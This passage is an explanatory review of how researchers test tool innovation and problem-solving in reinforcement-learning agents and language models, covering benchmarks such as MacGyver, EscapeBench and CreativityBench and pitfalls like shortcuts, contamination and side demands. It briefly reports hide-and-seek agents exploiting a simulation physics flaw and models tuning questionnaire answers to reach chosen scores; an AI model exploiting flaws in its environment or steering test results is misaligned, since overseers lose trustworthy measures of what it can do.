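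After 19,000 practice episodes, which took about a week of computing, the agent succeeded in 62% of test episodes with the T, 50% with the L and 45% with the I. It also found techniques that nobody had specifically rewarded. With the straight tool, it usually made a wide sweep that kept the object from slipping away, but sometimes it struck the object like a ball. When the tip of the L pointed the wrong way and the object was far off, the agent usually moved the tool around to the other side and hooked the object. When the object was close, the agent mostly swept it down with the shaft. It also occasionally threw the tool.

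Nguyen and Choe argue that the tools' shapes caused these differences, and the pattern supports this. But the agent had practised with all three shapes throughout training, so the test doesn't show what it would do with an unfamiliar tool. That makes the result hard to compare with the tool tests in level 10 of Animal-AI, where the layouts were new to every agent and the best entry passed fewer than one in ten.

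### Hide-and-seek

The best-known tool use by simulated agents came from a game of hide-and-seek that Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2019. Two teams played in an arena with boxes, ramps and walls. Hiders earned points when no seeker could see them, and seekers earned points when at least one of them could see a hider. The seekers had to stand still at the start while the hiders prepared. Agents could push objects and lock them in place, but they earned no reward for touching them. As each team improved, the other had a new problem to solve.

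| Games played, roughly | What the agents had learned to do |
|---|---|
| 25 million | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock it |
| 100 million | Seekers push a ramp against the shelter and climb in |
| 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps out of the way before the seekers can move |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes as well before they build |

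The researchers had expected locking the ramps to be the last strategy to emerge. Riding a box was possible only because the simulation let agents propel themselves even when they were off the floor, and the agents learned to exploit this during training. As Nguyen and Choe point out, though, the agents could only push and pull objects, which takes less control than gripping and wielding a tool.

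Box-riding was certainly new, since none of the designers had thought of it, but it is less clear that any agent invented it. A seeker in game 380 million rides a box because trial and error in earlier games made that move more likely. The seeker may not work anything out during that game, just as a wild crow that bends a twig may be doing what its genes and upbringing prepared it to do.

### Innovation in training and innovation in use

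A new use for an object can therefore arise during training, as small accidents accumulate in a network's weights over millions of episodes, or after training, when the agent faces a problem that its training did not cover. In the first case, the training process deserves the credit. We can learn much about how the agent will respond to unexpected situations only from the second case.

The number of attempts is the most useful clue. Suppose random behaviour solves a task once in a thousand attempts. A subject acting at random would have a 1% chance of solving it within ten attempts but would almost certainly solve it within 19,000, so only the early success needs an explanation other than chance. Eppe, Gumbsch and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical principles of embodied reinforcement learning*, likewise count a subject as a few-shot problem-solver if it needs ten trials or fewer.

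A low number of attempts is not enough by itself, because the subject's prior experience matters as much as how long it took. The reaching arm often succeeded on its first attempt at a new arrangement, but it had been trained on thousands of similar ones.

| Subject | What it had before the test | Attempts at the new problem |
|---|---|---|
| Betty | Experience with ready-made hooks, and perhaps a habit of bending twigs | Succeeded on the first trial without a hooked wire |
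| Epstein's pigeons | Weeks of training in each part | Four of four succeeded in the first test |
| Artificial pigeons | Training in each part | Few succeeded at first; the rest needed repeated trials |
| iCub | Built-in rules for comparing objects | One drop for each of eight objects |
| Reaching arm | 19,000 episodes with the same three tools | No new tool to try |
| Hide-and-seek agents | No training in tool use | Tens to hundreds of millions of games |

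Gizzi, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents*, describe more strictly what an agent starts with. They list the states and actions it already represents, and call a solution creative only if the agent could not reach the goal with that list and extended it. In their example, a robot must leave a room with the lights off, but the lights stay off only while something presses a switch. The robot knows how to push a box to an empty square. If it discovers that it can push the box onto the switch, it has added an action to its list. By this standard iCub was not creative, because its list already included dropping an object in the jar.

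The definition works well for a planning program whose list anyone can read. A trained neural network has no such list, so researchers would have to infer what it already represents, perhaps with probes like those Bush and colleagues used on the Sokoban agent.

The Virtual Tools game, which Kelsey Allen, Kevin Smith and Joshua Tenenbaum introduced in 2020, measures how many attempts a player needs to solve a physical puzzle. The player sees a scene with a ball, a goal and some obstacles, picks one of three oddly shaped objects, and chooses where to drop it to get the ball into the goal. Every level requires a different trick, such as tipping a lever or propping something up. People usually need only a few attempts.

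The researchers' model of how people do this has three steps. It samples a few promising placements, favouring those near objects that could move the ball. It tests each one in an approximate physics simulation and acts when a result looks good enough. If the real attempt fails, the model uses the result to update its estimate of which placements are promising. The model matched people's performance well across the levels, but less well when the researchers removed one of the steps. It could solve a level it had never seen because it did most of its trial and error in simulation, where failures don't count as attempts. The researchers supplied the physics, though, so the model doesn't show how an agent could learn a simulation good enough for this.

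Eppe and colleagues saw the same gap in robots. They described a crow that used a stick to get a stone out of a tube and then used the stone to release food, though it had never encountered that combination before. In 2020, they wrote that no artificial system had done anything comparable in a continuous physical space. They thought the necessary parts, including predictive models and a way to break a task into reusable pieces, already existed in separate programs.

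Their verdict is now out of date, because language models can control robots that they were never specifically built to control. In the humanoid test by Artificial Analysis, the models kept only their own notes and code from practice, so anything they learned about the task, they learned during use. The same rules would suit a test of tool innovation. A researcher could confirm in advance that the robot can grip and lift every object in the room, remove the obvious tool, and count how many attempts the robot needs to find another. A second room with the obvious tool still in it would provide a control, which Betty's experiment lacked.

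## Finding new uses for objects: tests of language models

To improvise a tool, a robot has to think of a substitute and then handle it. A language model can attempt the first step without the second if researchers describe the objects in words. Tests of this ability draw on research on human problem-solving as much as on animal research. Like the crow tasks, they present a goal and a set of objects but no standard tool.

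The best-known human experiment is the candle problem, which the psychologist Karl Duncker published in the first half of the twentieth century. He gave people a candle and a box of tacks and asked them to fix the candle to a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) recounts that people struggled to see the box as a candle holder because they saw it as a container. A later experiment by Robert Adamson confirmed that seeing an object in its usual role makes it harder to think of other uses. Psychologists call this bias functional fixedness.

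A language model might be especially prone to functional fixedness, since most of what people write about an object concerns its ordinary use. But a model's training text also describes far more unusual uses than any one person has read about.

### Everyday problems in writing

Tian, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *MacGyver*, created 1,683 written problems to test for functional fixedness. They had GPT-4 invent an everyday problem, add details that ruled out an earlier solution, and then add objects that were probably useless. Human checkers judged 377 of the problems unsolvable. Of the other 1,306, they thought 1,073 required using an object in an unconventional way.

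In one problem, you want to heat leftover pizza in a hotel room without a microwave. You have an iron, socks, a mug, a notepad, a robe, an electric kettle, foil and a hairdryer, and the iron must not touch the pizza. GPT-4 suggested boiling water in the kettle and heating the wrapped pizza with the steam. The human answer, wrapping the pizza in foil and ironing it, was quicker.

Tian and colleagues gave 323 of the problems to seven models and 252 people in the UK, and had other people grade the answers. A randomly chosen human answer was correct 65.1% of the time. Most of the models scored 35% to 42%, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 scored higher but still below the human figure.

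People outperformed GPT-4 because GPT-4 seldom recognised that a problem had no solution, not because people found more new uses for objects. When Tian and colleagues collected several answers per problem, people were on average slightly less likely than GPT-4 to produce a working solution, which the researchers think may be due to functional fixedness. People also did better on household problems, while GPT-4 did better on specialised ones, such as using garlic to rid flowers of aphids.

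Tian and colleagues then examined 200 of GPT-4's unworkable solutions and sorted the mistakes.

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool in a way that would not work | 42.4% | Stapling tape to broken glasses |
| Taking steps that do not serve the goal | 17.7% | Cutting up a comforter to save space when packing |
| Using tools that were not there | 16.9% | |
| Misjudging space | 10.8% | Putting a shoe box inside a DVD case |
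| Ignoring a stated restriction | 9.5% | |

GPT-4 readily proposed unusual uses for objects, and its most common mistake was to propose uses that were physically impossible. Functional fixedness would produce nearly the opposite mistake, such as a person not seeing that a box could hold a candle. Asking GPT-4 to check each step reduced the share of unworkable solutions by 9.7 percentage points. Asking it to list what each object could do before solving the problem reduced that share by only 4.3 points, but raised the share of efficient solutions by 6.5 points.

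### Escape rooms

A crow that pokes at food with a stick finds out at once if the stick is too short, but MacGyver gives no such feedback. *EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2024) provides it by turning escape-room games into text. The player can move between scenes, click on an item, apply a tool to an item, type something into an item or combine two tools. In one puzzle, the player uses soap to loosen a rusty zip. In another, they fasten a weight and a brush to a chain and drop them down a pipe to clear a blockage above a fireplace.

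The 36 game settings include easier and harder versions of the same games. A player who takes 50 actions without completing a key step or finding a new tool gets a hint. Every player therefore finishes eventually, and the number of hints shows how much help each one needed. A player who knew every solution would need about 108 actions.

Qian and colleagues also built an agent with two extra modules. The reflection module keeps a list of unsolved tasks and the actions that have failed on each. Whenever the model finds a new task or tool, the foresight module prompts it to propose possible uses and try the promising ones.

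| Player | Hints per game | Actions per game | Progress before first hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4.3 | 258 | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.0 | 690 | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 10.3 | 724 | 25% |
| GPT-4o with both modules | 5.0 | 453 | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.5 | 982 | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-70B with both modules | 7.9 | 645 | 31% |

With both the reflection and foresight modules, GPT-4o needed hardly more hints than people did, though it still took many more actions. On the games of normal difficulty, reflection alone cut GPT-4o's hints from 9.8 to 6.8, foresight alone cut them to 7.2, and the two together cut them to 5.0. Smaller models gained less from the modules.

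Reflection helped partly by making up for the models' limited memory. They could see only their last ten actions, so a list of failed attempts gave them information that a human player would remember. Some of the original gap between models and people therefore comes from the interface. The gain from foresight is harder to explain by memory, and it suggests that the models could think of more uses than they normally tried. In one game, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the card that fitted a safe but only clicked on the safe once before leaving.

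Another limitation of EscapeBench is that a clever idea fails if the game's designers did not think of it. *Beyond One Path* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game engine but includes four solutions for each stage of a game. To deal with a beehive, for example, a player can put on protective clothing, calm the bees with smoke from a burning newspaper, ring an expert whose number is on a flyer, or lure the swarm to a tree. Each player gets four attempts at a game, and once a solution has worked, the player cannot use it again.

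People found 79.9% of the 56 solutions on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 53.6% and GPT-5.4 found 48.2%. When one approach stopped working, the models tended to try a different tool that worked on the same principle. This resembles what psychologists call a mental set, the habit of sticking with a familiar way of solving a problem. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) illustrates the idea with Abraham Luchins's experiments on measuring water with jugs. The models, however, again had a memory of only ten steps, so some may have returned to an idea because their earlier attempt was no longer in memory.

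EscapeBench's two modules helped the models find more of these solutions, but a language model rated their unsuccessful attempts as less original. Park and colleagues had more success with a method that temporarily hides the goal and past failures from the model while it lists things it could do with the objects. The model then sees the goal again and picks from the list. All four models they tested this way found more solutions.

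### From the object to the right part

MacGyver needed human graders, who are slow and expensive. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) automated most of the scoring by reducing each solution to the name of an object and one of its parts. They reasoned that a new use depends on a chain of four links. For example, a key (the object) has a tip (the part) that is rigid and sharp (the attribute), which makes it possible to cut the tape on a box (the affordance).

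The team had GPT-5.2 write out such chains for household objects, which produced 26,238 parts and 157,427 affordances. To make each task, they picked an affordance, had GPT-5.2 write a problem that the affordance would solve, and added 3 to 12 other objects to the scene. GPT-5.2 also compared the intended answer with the alternatives, and the team discarded cases where another part or object was better or nearly as good. This left 14,280 tasks. The model being tested gets a full description of every part, so it doesn't need to know, for example, what a key is made of.

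In their instructions to GPT-5.2, Qian and colleagues describe a pair of reading glasses with a glass lens that, if broken, could cut thin, soft things such as tape. Suppose a task based on this entry is to open a taped parcel without scissors, and the intended answer is the lens. Four possible answers would score as follows.

| Answer | Object | Part | Marks for the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
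| Break the lens and slice the tape with a piece of it | Right | Right | High, because the preparation is included |
| Slice the tape with the lens | Right | Right | Low for preparation, because the lens is still whole |
| Push the end of one arm through the tape | Right | Wrong | None |
| Drag the tip of a key along the tape | Wrong | Wrong | None |

A program compares the names, which must match exactly. If both names are right, another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, grades the instructions. It gives 0, 1 or 2 for each of several qualities, such as whether the tested model prepared the tool, whether the action relies on the right attributes and whether a person could do it. The researchers convert these marks to a scale from 1 to 5.

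Many people would prefer the third answer because it leaves the glasses intact. The fourth is the example Qian and colleagues use to introduce creative tool use. Their checks should have discarded the task or removed the key from the scene, but only if GPT-5.2 identified these answers as at least as good.

On average, the ten models named the right object in 51.5% of tasks but the right object and part in only 19.1%, a relative drop of 63%. They did better than chance, which would give the right object about 14% of the time and the right part about 2%. The table shows results for seven of the models and for ten people with scientific or technical backgrounds, who attempted 100 of the tasks. The last two columns give Gemini's scores out of 5 for how feasible the proposed action was. The scores for wrong answers come from a separate analysis of the models' errors.

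| Subject | Right object | Right object and part | Feasibility when both right | Feasibility when both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 25.9% | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 21.5% | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 48.6% | 16.9% | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5% | 16.7% | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.9% | 15.3% | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57.2% | 11.9% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
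| People | 45.0% | 14.6% | | |

Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, beat all three GPT-5 models at finding the intended tool, but when GPT-5.2 did find it, its explanations of how to use it were much better. Qian and colleagues conclude that discovering new uses for objects is a different ability from general reasoning.

Models also did worse when the intended use was rare. Telling them to reason step by step about parts and attributes made little difference. On a tenth of the tasks, GPT-5.2's score went from 14.2% to 14.0% and Qwen3-32B's from 24.9% to 25.9%, and no model gained more than four percentage points. When the models had to request each object's description instead of getting them all at once, Qwen3-32B fell to 7.0% and GPT-5.2 to 8.3%. Most models looked at only a few objects before answering.

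### How far to trust the answer key

The human results in the table weaken the claim that models have a special difficulty with parts. People's scores fell by 68%, from 45.0% to 14.6%, slightly more than the models' average fall. Qian and colleagues attribute the human drop to the effort of keeping track of dozens of parts from written descriptions, which must explain some of it. But people would also get similar scores if many tasks had several good answers and the key listed only one.

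GPT-5.2's own score is another reason to doubt the answer key. The model helped write the tasks and check that no other answer was better, yet when it took the test, it chose a different answer 82% of the time. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because inventing a problem for a known solution is easier than finding the solution among many candidates.

The feasibility marks are the clearest sign of a problem. Qwen3-32B's and Llama-3-70B's wrong answers were less feasible than their right ones, as expected of real mistakes. GPT-5.2's wrong answers were almost as feasible as its right ones, and more feasible than Qwen3-32B's right ones. Gemini may have given GPT-5.2 higher marks because its answers were better written. If not, GPT-5.2 was often proposing sensible solutions that were not in the key, and its lower score shows only that Qwen3-32B's answers matched the key more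 often.

Qian and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence to support the answer key. The first is that Gemini preferred the intended answer to the model's wrong answer in more than 95% of comparisons. This is a weak check, because the researchers had shown Gemini the argument for the intended answer, taken from the task's construction, and no argument for the other answer. The same problem affects their finding that most errors were physical impossibilities, because Gemini sorted the errors by reading those arguments. The second piece of evidence is stronger. After attempting the tasks, the human participants saw the intended answers and the reasons for them, and rated how convincing they were at 3.6 out of 5 on average. That rating is respectable, but many tasks could still have a second good answer.

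The low scores are therefore weak evidence that models can't find new uses for objects. A better test would show people the model's answer and the intended one without saying which was which, and let them mark both as correct.

### Pictures and newer models

In *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models*, the same team (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of the written description with an image of a scene and let models ask for close-ups of objects and parts. On 333 tasks, GPT-5.4 found the right object and part 19.2% of the time and Qwen3-VL-32B 24.0% of the time. The two models seem to have failed for different reasons. When Qwen3-VL-32B chose the wrong object, it had already inspected the right one up close in 75% of cases, while GPT-5.4 had done so in only 22%.

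Training a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on examples from 868 other tasks raised its score from 15.6% to 41.7%. None of those tasks shared an object with the test. The training rewarded the model for connecting what was visible to what a part could do. But the practice tasks came from the same collection of affordances that GPT-5.2 had written, so the model may partly have learned the kind of answer GPT-5.2 tends to give. Testing the trained model on problems written by people would help show how much of the improvement came from this.

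All these studies are from May 2026 or earlier, and none includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Models improved so much at the ARC-AGI-3 games between March and November that scores from May are a poor guide to how well the leading models of December can find new uses for objects.

### When the environment checks the answer

A more basic problem, which newer models would not solve, is that nobody carries out the solutions. If a crow's tool reaches the food, the crow eats, even if the experimenter had not thought of that tool. In MacGyver a reader decides whether the plan would work, in CreativityBench the answer must match a name, and in EscapeBench the program accepts only the combinations written into it. A model can lose marks for a good idea in any of these tests, and in MacGyver it can also gain marks for a bad idea that sounds right.

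Software comes closer to the crow's situation because a program either runs or fails. *AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 270 escape-room puzzles built from working functions, such as tools for decoding messages and handling files. The agent must work out which functions to call, with which inputs, and in what order. The environment runs each valid call and checks the final answer against one that a program computed in advance, so no judge has to decide whether a plan is plausible. At least one person solved each puzzle, so none is impossible.

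| Subject | Success with 5 linked tools and items | Success with 25 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.3% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.7% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 13.3% |

The models performed close to the level of people on short puzzles but fell behind as the chains of steps grew longer. Guo and colleagues attribute most of the failures to models losing track of clues and earlier results. Models often solved most of the steps in a puzzle without completing the chain.

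These failures are easier to interpret than those on CreativityBench because the answers marked wrong are in fact wrong. However, the agents use each function for the purpose its designer intended, so the puzzles test whether an agent can work out an unfamiliar procedure, not whether it can find a new use for a tool. A software version of the candle problem would remove the function designed for the job, leave others that could do it indirectly, and accept any method that produced the right result.

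## When a test result supports a claim about ability

Running an agent's solution in a program can show whether the solution worked, but not how the agent found it. Researchers who infer ability from a test can credit a subject with an ability it lacks or deny it an ability it has. Voudouris and colleagues call these mistakes overattribution and underattribution.

A result favours one explanation over another only if it is more probable under that explanation, as with the two invented agents that looked for hidden food. A pass is little evidence of ability if a subject that has memorised the answer passes as often as one with the ability. We also learn little from a failure if the apparatus is so awkward that able subjects nearly always fail too.

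### Crediting an ability that is absent

A subject may pass a test without the ability it is meant to measure by using a shortcut, which is some other feature of the test that leads to the right answer. Some image-recognition networks identify objects more accurately than people do, but Voudouris and colleagues point out that changes to an image too small for people to notice can make the networks' accuracy collapse, because they rely mostly on textures and patterns. In ordinary photographs, objects appear with their usual textures, so a high score could not show whether a network was recognizing the object or only its texture.

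The prompt can also give a cue, as the personas did in the marshmallow experiments.

Language models pose a problem that animals do not, because the models were trained on descriptions of many of the experiments. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall the questions, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a chosen score.

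The simplest check is to reword the question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording benchmark questions lowered models' accuracy by 19.8 percentage points in both law and ethics, but by only 5.1 in mathematics and 2.1 in history. Accuracy fell more in subjects where more of the questions had already appeared online, which suggests memorisation. Some of the fall in law could instead come from the rewording itself, since legal answers often depend on exact wording.

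Researchers can also change a problem's surface details while keeping its logic. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) gave models planning problems in a standard form and in a disguised form. GPT-4.1 solved 20 standard problems and no disguised ones, so it probably depended on familiar names. GPT-5 solved 205 standard problems and 152 disguised ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the original problem behind the disguise in four of the eight types. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems in total when they were disguised, which is good evidence that it was planning rather than recalling.

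Disguising the wording of a problem does not always make it harder for a model. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025), models wrote programs to solve planning problems. They sometimes did better when meaningless symbols replaced ordinary words, so that "at dog kitchen" became "p2 o1 o3".

A more demanding check changes the problem so that the textbook answer becomes wrong, as when the bag of popcorn in the false-belief story became transparent. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses "unpuzzles", which are famous puzzles altered to make them trivial. If a model fails an unpuzzle because the wording resembles the original, it should solve the same trivial problem in a new setting. The researchers had strong models rewrite 64 unpuzzles with new settings, but kept a rewritten puzzle only if the model that wrote it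 could also solve it. That model's score on the new versions therefore partly reflects this selection, so the comparison is fair only for other models.

### A study that separated recognition from behaviour

Bose (2026) combined several of these controls in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. One experiment was Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which a person has to say which of three lines matches another after several other people, secretly working with the experimenter, have all given the same wrong answer. The right answer is obvious, but people go along with the group about a third of the time.

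Bose showed each model scripted wrong answers from five other participants. The prompt described the task as a replication of the Asch experiment in half the runs and as a routine group task in the other half. He also replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols in half the runs. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model followed the group.

| Model | Lines, not named | Lines, named | Symbols, not named | Symbols, named |
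|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.0 | 83.3 | 0.0 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

A researcher who tested only gpt-oss-120B, and told it the experiment's name, would have concluded that the model was far more conformist than people. The model never followed the group when it wasn't given the name. When it did follow the group, it often stated the right answer in its explanation and then overrode it, so it had not misjudged the lines.

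The model may have recognised the experiment and produced the famous result. It may also have read the words "Asch conformity experiment" as a request to conform. Giving the model the wrong name for the task would help distinguish between these explanations, but Bose has not yet tried this.

Another of his experiments shows how a control can go wrong. Anchoring is the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a person's later estimate towards it. On real facts, gpt-oss-120B showed no anchoring, but on invented quantities its estimates followed the number almost completely. Inventing the quantities had changed the problem as well as the story, because the number in the prompt was then the only information available and using it was reasonable.

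A model that has read about an experiment also may not behave like the original subjects. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 language models 258 experiments from 100 published papers and measured how well the models' average answers matched people's, with 1 a perfect match. The best model scored 0.59 on the text experiments, whereas one half of the human participants matched the other half at 0.93. Models that recited the published results should have scored higher.

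### Denying an ability that is present

An experimenter can also set a task that no subject could pass. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by researchers at Apple, reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on planning puzzles beyond a certain size. In one puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that this puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The Apple team had scored the models as failing these impossible versions.

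*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated the test with only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty. The Apple team used other models, so this does not show that those models would have succeeded too.

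The dispute over a second puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, is harder to resolve. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, or 255 for eight disks. Lawsen argued that models stopped early because the full list of moves was so long. The Apple team replied that models failed well within their length limits, and that with eight disks they typically made their first mistake around move 40. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at about eight disks.

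Even so, these failures are weak evidence that the models did not know the method. A subject that knows it but gets one move in 40 wrong will complete all 255 moves correctly less than 0.2% of the time. Lawsen asked four models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though he ran few trials. His version doesn't require thousands of flawless moves, but it could more easily lead us to credit a model with an ability it lacks, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that the model may have memorised. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* reports that newer models can produce valid plans of more than 200 steps.

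Sometimes a model scores poorly because the answer key is at fault. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks on topics such as morality, irony and social situations. On average, people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, which asks whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. A model that loses marks on that benchmark may be giving the answer most people would give.

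### Side demands

A side demand is something difficult that a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. For example, babies of six to nine months look towards an object when somebody names it, long before they can say the word, so a test of word understanding that required speech would miss what they know.

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) looked for the same effect in language models. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the question is what the coat costs. The correct answer is $1.50, but $3 is tempting. Hu and Frank either let the model write its own answer or compared the probabilities it assigned to these two answers. To test grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was correct or compared the probabilities it assigned to the sentences.

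Models did better when the side demands were lower, and the difference was greatest for smaller or less-trained models. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate the gap in ability between a small model and a large one. An easier format can also distort results, because the answer options may make the choice artificially easy or hard.

The way a model receives text can also be a side demand. A language model processes text in chunks called tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8302080 became 830, 208 and 0. Writing the number as 8,302,080 changed the groups to 8, 302 and 080. With commas, the groups in an addition problem lined up by thousands and millions, as they do when people add on paper.

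In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) measured how the grouping of digits into tokens affected the addition of seven- to nine-digit numbers. Adding commas changed the grouping and raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Symbols such as # and $ worked about as well, so familiarity with commas did not explain the gain. Separators that kept the old grouping did not help, so the extra tokens did not explain it either.

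GPT-3.5's mistakes suggest the same cause. When the answer had more digits than either number being added, and the numbers were written without commas, the model was right only 8% of the time. In almost all its wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, the first of the second group, was wrong. A model with no grasp of addition would be unlikely to make such a regular mistake. The models tested dated from March 2023, and Singh and Strouse found that the effect was already smaller in larger models.

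### Five principles from animal research

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, turned the precautions of animal researchers into five principles for testing language models.

| Principle | Example from animal research |
|---|---|
| Design controls as a hostile critic would | Chimpanzees chose the picture that matched a sample over 90% of the time, but controls showed that they had learned 17 separate rules and no general idea of matching |
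| Vary the materials | A study of counting in macaques used seven sets of images, so that neither the size of the shapes nor the area they covered could give the answer away |
| Study the kinds of failure as well as the number | Pigeons, monkeys and people all find it easier to compare items that are far apart in a sequence |
| Keep behaviour separate from its cause | Adult meerkats bring injured prey to their young, which researchers can call "functional" teaching without claiming that the adults know what the young have yet to learn |
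| Meet the subject where it is | A fish that cannot ride a bicycle has not failed a test of intelligence |

The first and last principles can conflict, because a control against a shortcut may add a side demand, and a change that helps the subject may open a new shortcut. Rane and colleagues recommend being hostile to the theory without putting the subject at a disadvantage.

*Position* tries out the principles on transitive inference, which means concluding that A is greater than C when told that A is greater than B and B is greater than C. The only model tested was GPT-4o. In the first experiment, the prompt listed the six neighbouring pairs from a sequence of seven items, and the model had to compare every possible pair. The items were animals in their true order of size, animals in reverse order, or random strings of characters. The relation was either "bigger" or the symbol ">".

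The second experiment followed a standard animal design and did not state any relation between the words. In each trial, the model saw two words, picked one and was told whether it was correct. A was always correct against B, B against C, and so on up to G. After ten trials with each of these six pairs, the model was tested on new pairs such as B and F. The new pairs excluded A and G because A had always been correct and G never had.

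| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three items, simple question | 100% |
| Animals in true order | 97% |
| Random strings | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order | 78% |
| Word pairs learned from feedback | 40% (guessing gives 50%) |

The 97% score for animals in true size order is poor evidence of inference, because a model can answer correctly from general knowledge of animal sizes. That knowledge doesn't help with random strings, and 92% on those is a good score. The score fell to 78% when the prompt contradicted the animals' real sizes, which suggests that the model sometimes answered from general knowledge instead of the prompt.

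In the first experiment, GPT-4o's errors resembled those of animals and people. It was more accurate with items further apart in the list, and it remembered pairs from the beginning and very end better than pairs from the middle. In the second experiment, it learned each pair within three to five trials but then did no better than guessing on the new pairs, however far apart the items were.

The evidence from Rane and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that GPT-4o had no general ability to make transitive inferences. Learning that B beats C and C beats D implies that B beats D only if the words have a ranking, and there is no ranking in a game like rock, paper, scissors. GPT-4o may have failed to suspect a ranking or been unable to use one. Telling it that the words were in order, without revealing the order, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

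In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) found that models with more than about ten billion parameters (adjustable internal values) could work out unstated relations, even between things with made-up names. The models mostly stored relations as separate links and combined them when a question required it. When the researchers altered the stored links, the models' answers changed as the researchers had predicted. This is stronger evidence than a score alone because it connects the answers to the process that produced them.

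### Rerunning a result with a hostile control

Mitchell argues in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that AI researchers seldom repeat a finding with a control designed to overturn it. She gives an example of such a control from psychology. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down. Nearly all later reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred kind behaviour. In 2012 another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the scenes with the helper. When they moved the bounce to the scenes with the other puppet, babies preferred that puppet instead.

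In 2015, the original study's first author replied that the new puppet shows had made the climber's goal unclear. In 2024, 17 years after the original experiment, researchers in 37 laboratories repeated it with many more babies and found no significant preference for the helper.

Mitchell and Martha Lewis applied the same approach to AI. A 2023 paper had reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people at analogies such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Lewis and Mitchell asked similar questions about alphabets in a scrambled order, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models did much worse.

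Mitchell blames the culture of AI conferences, where reviewers tend to dismiss such work as "incremental". The field's speed is another obstacle, because a model may be out of date before anyone repeats the experiment. But researchers can respond quickly. In the argument over the Apple puzzles, Lawsen's comment appeared within days of the paper, and a replication followed within months.

### Objections to comparing animals and machines

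Some researchers think that methods from animal research are not worth applying to language models, because the models consume so much data and depend so heavily on language that they are too unlike any living thing. Rane and colleagues reply that animal research already studies very different creatures, and has tested transitive inference in both rats and wasps. Voudouris and colleagues appeal to what they call the cognition thesis, that cognition can emerge in many differently built systems if their parts are arranged in the right way. This thesis is an assumption that good test scores do not prove, but the methods do not depend on it, because a control that rules out a shortcut does so whether or not the subject has a brain. Knowledge of which shortcuts animals are likely to take is less useful for testing language models, which may have memorised the experiments.

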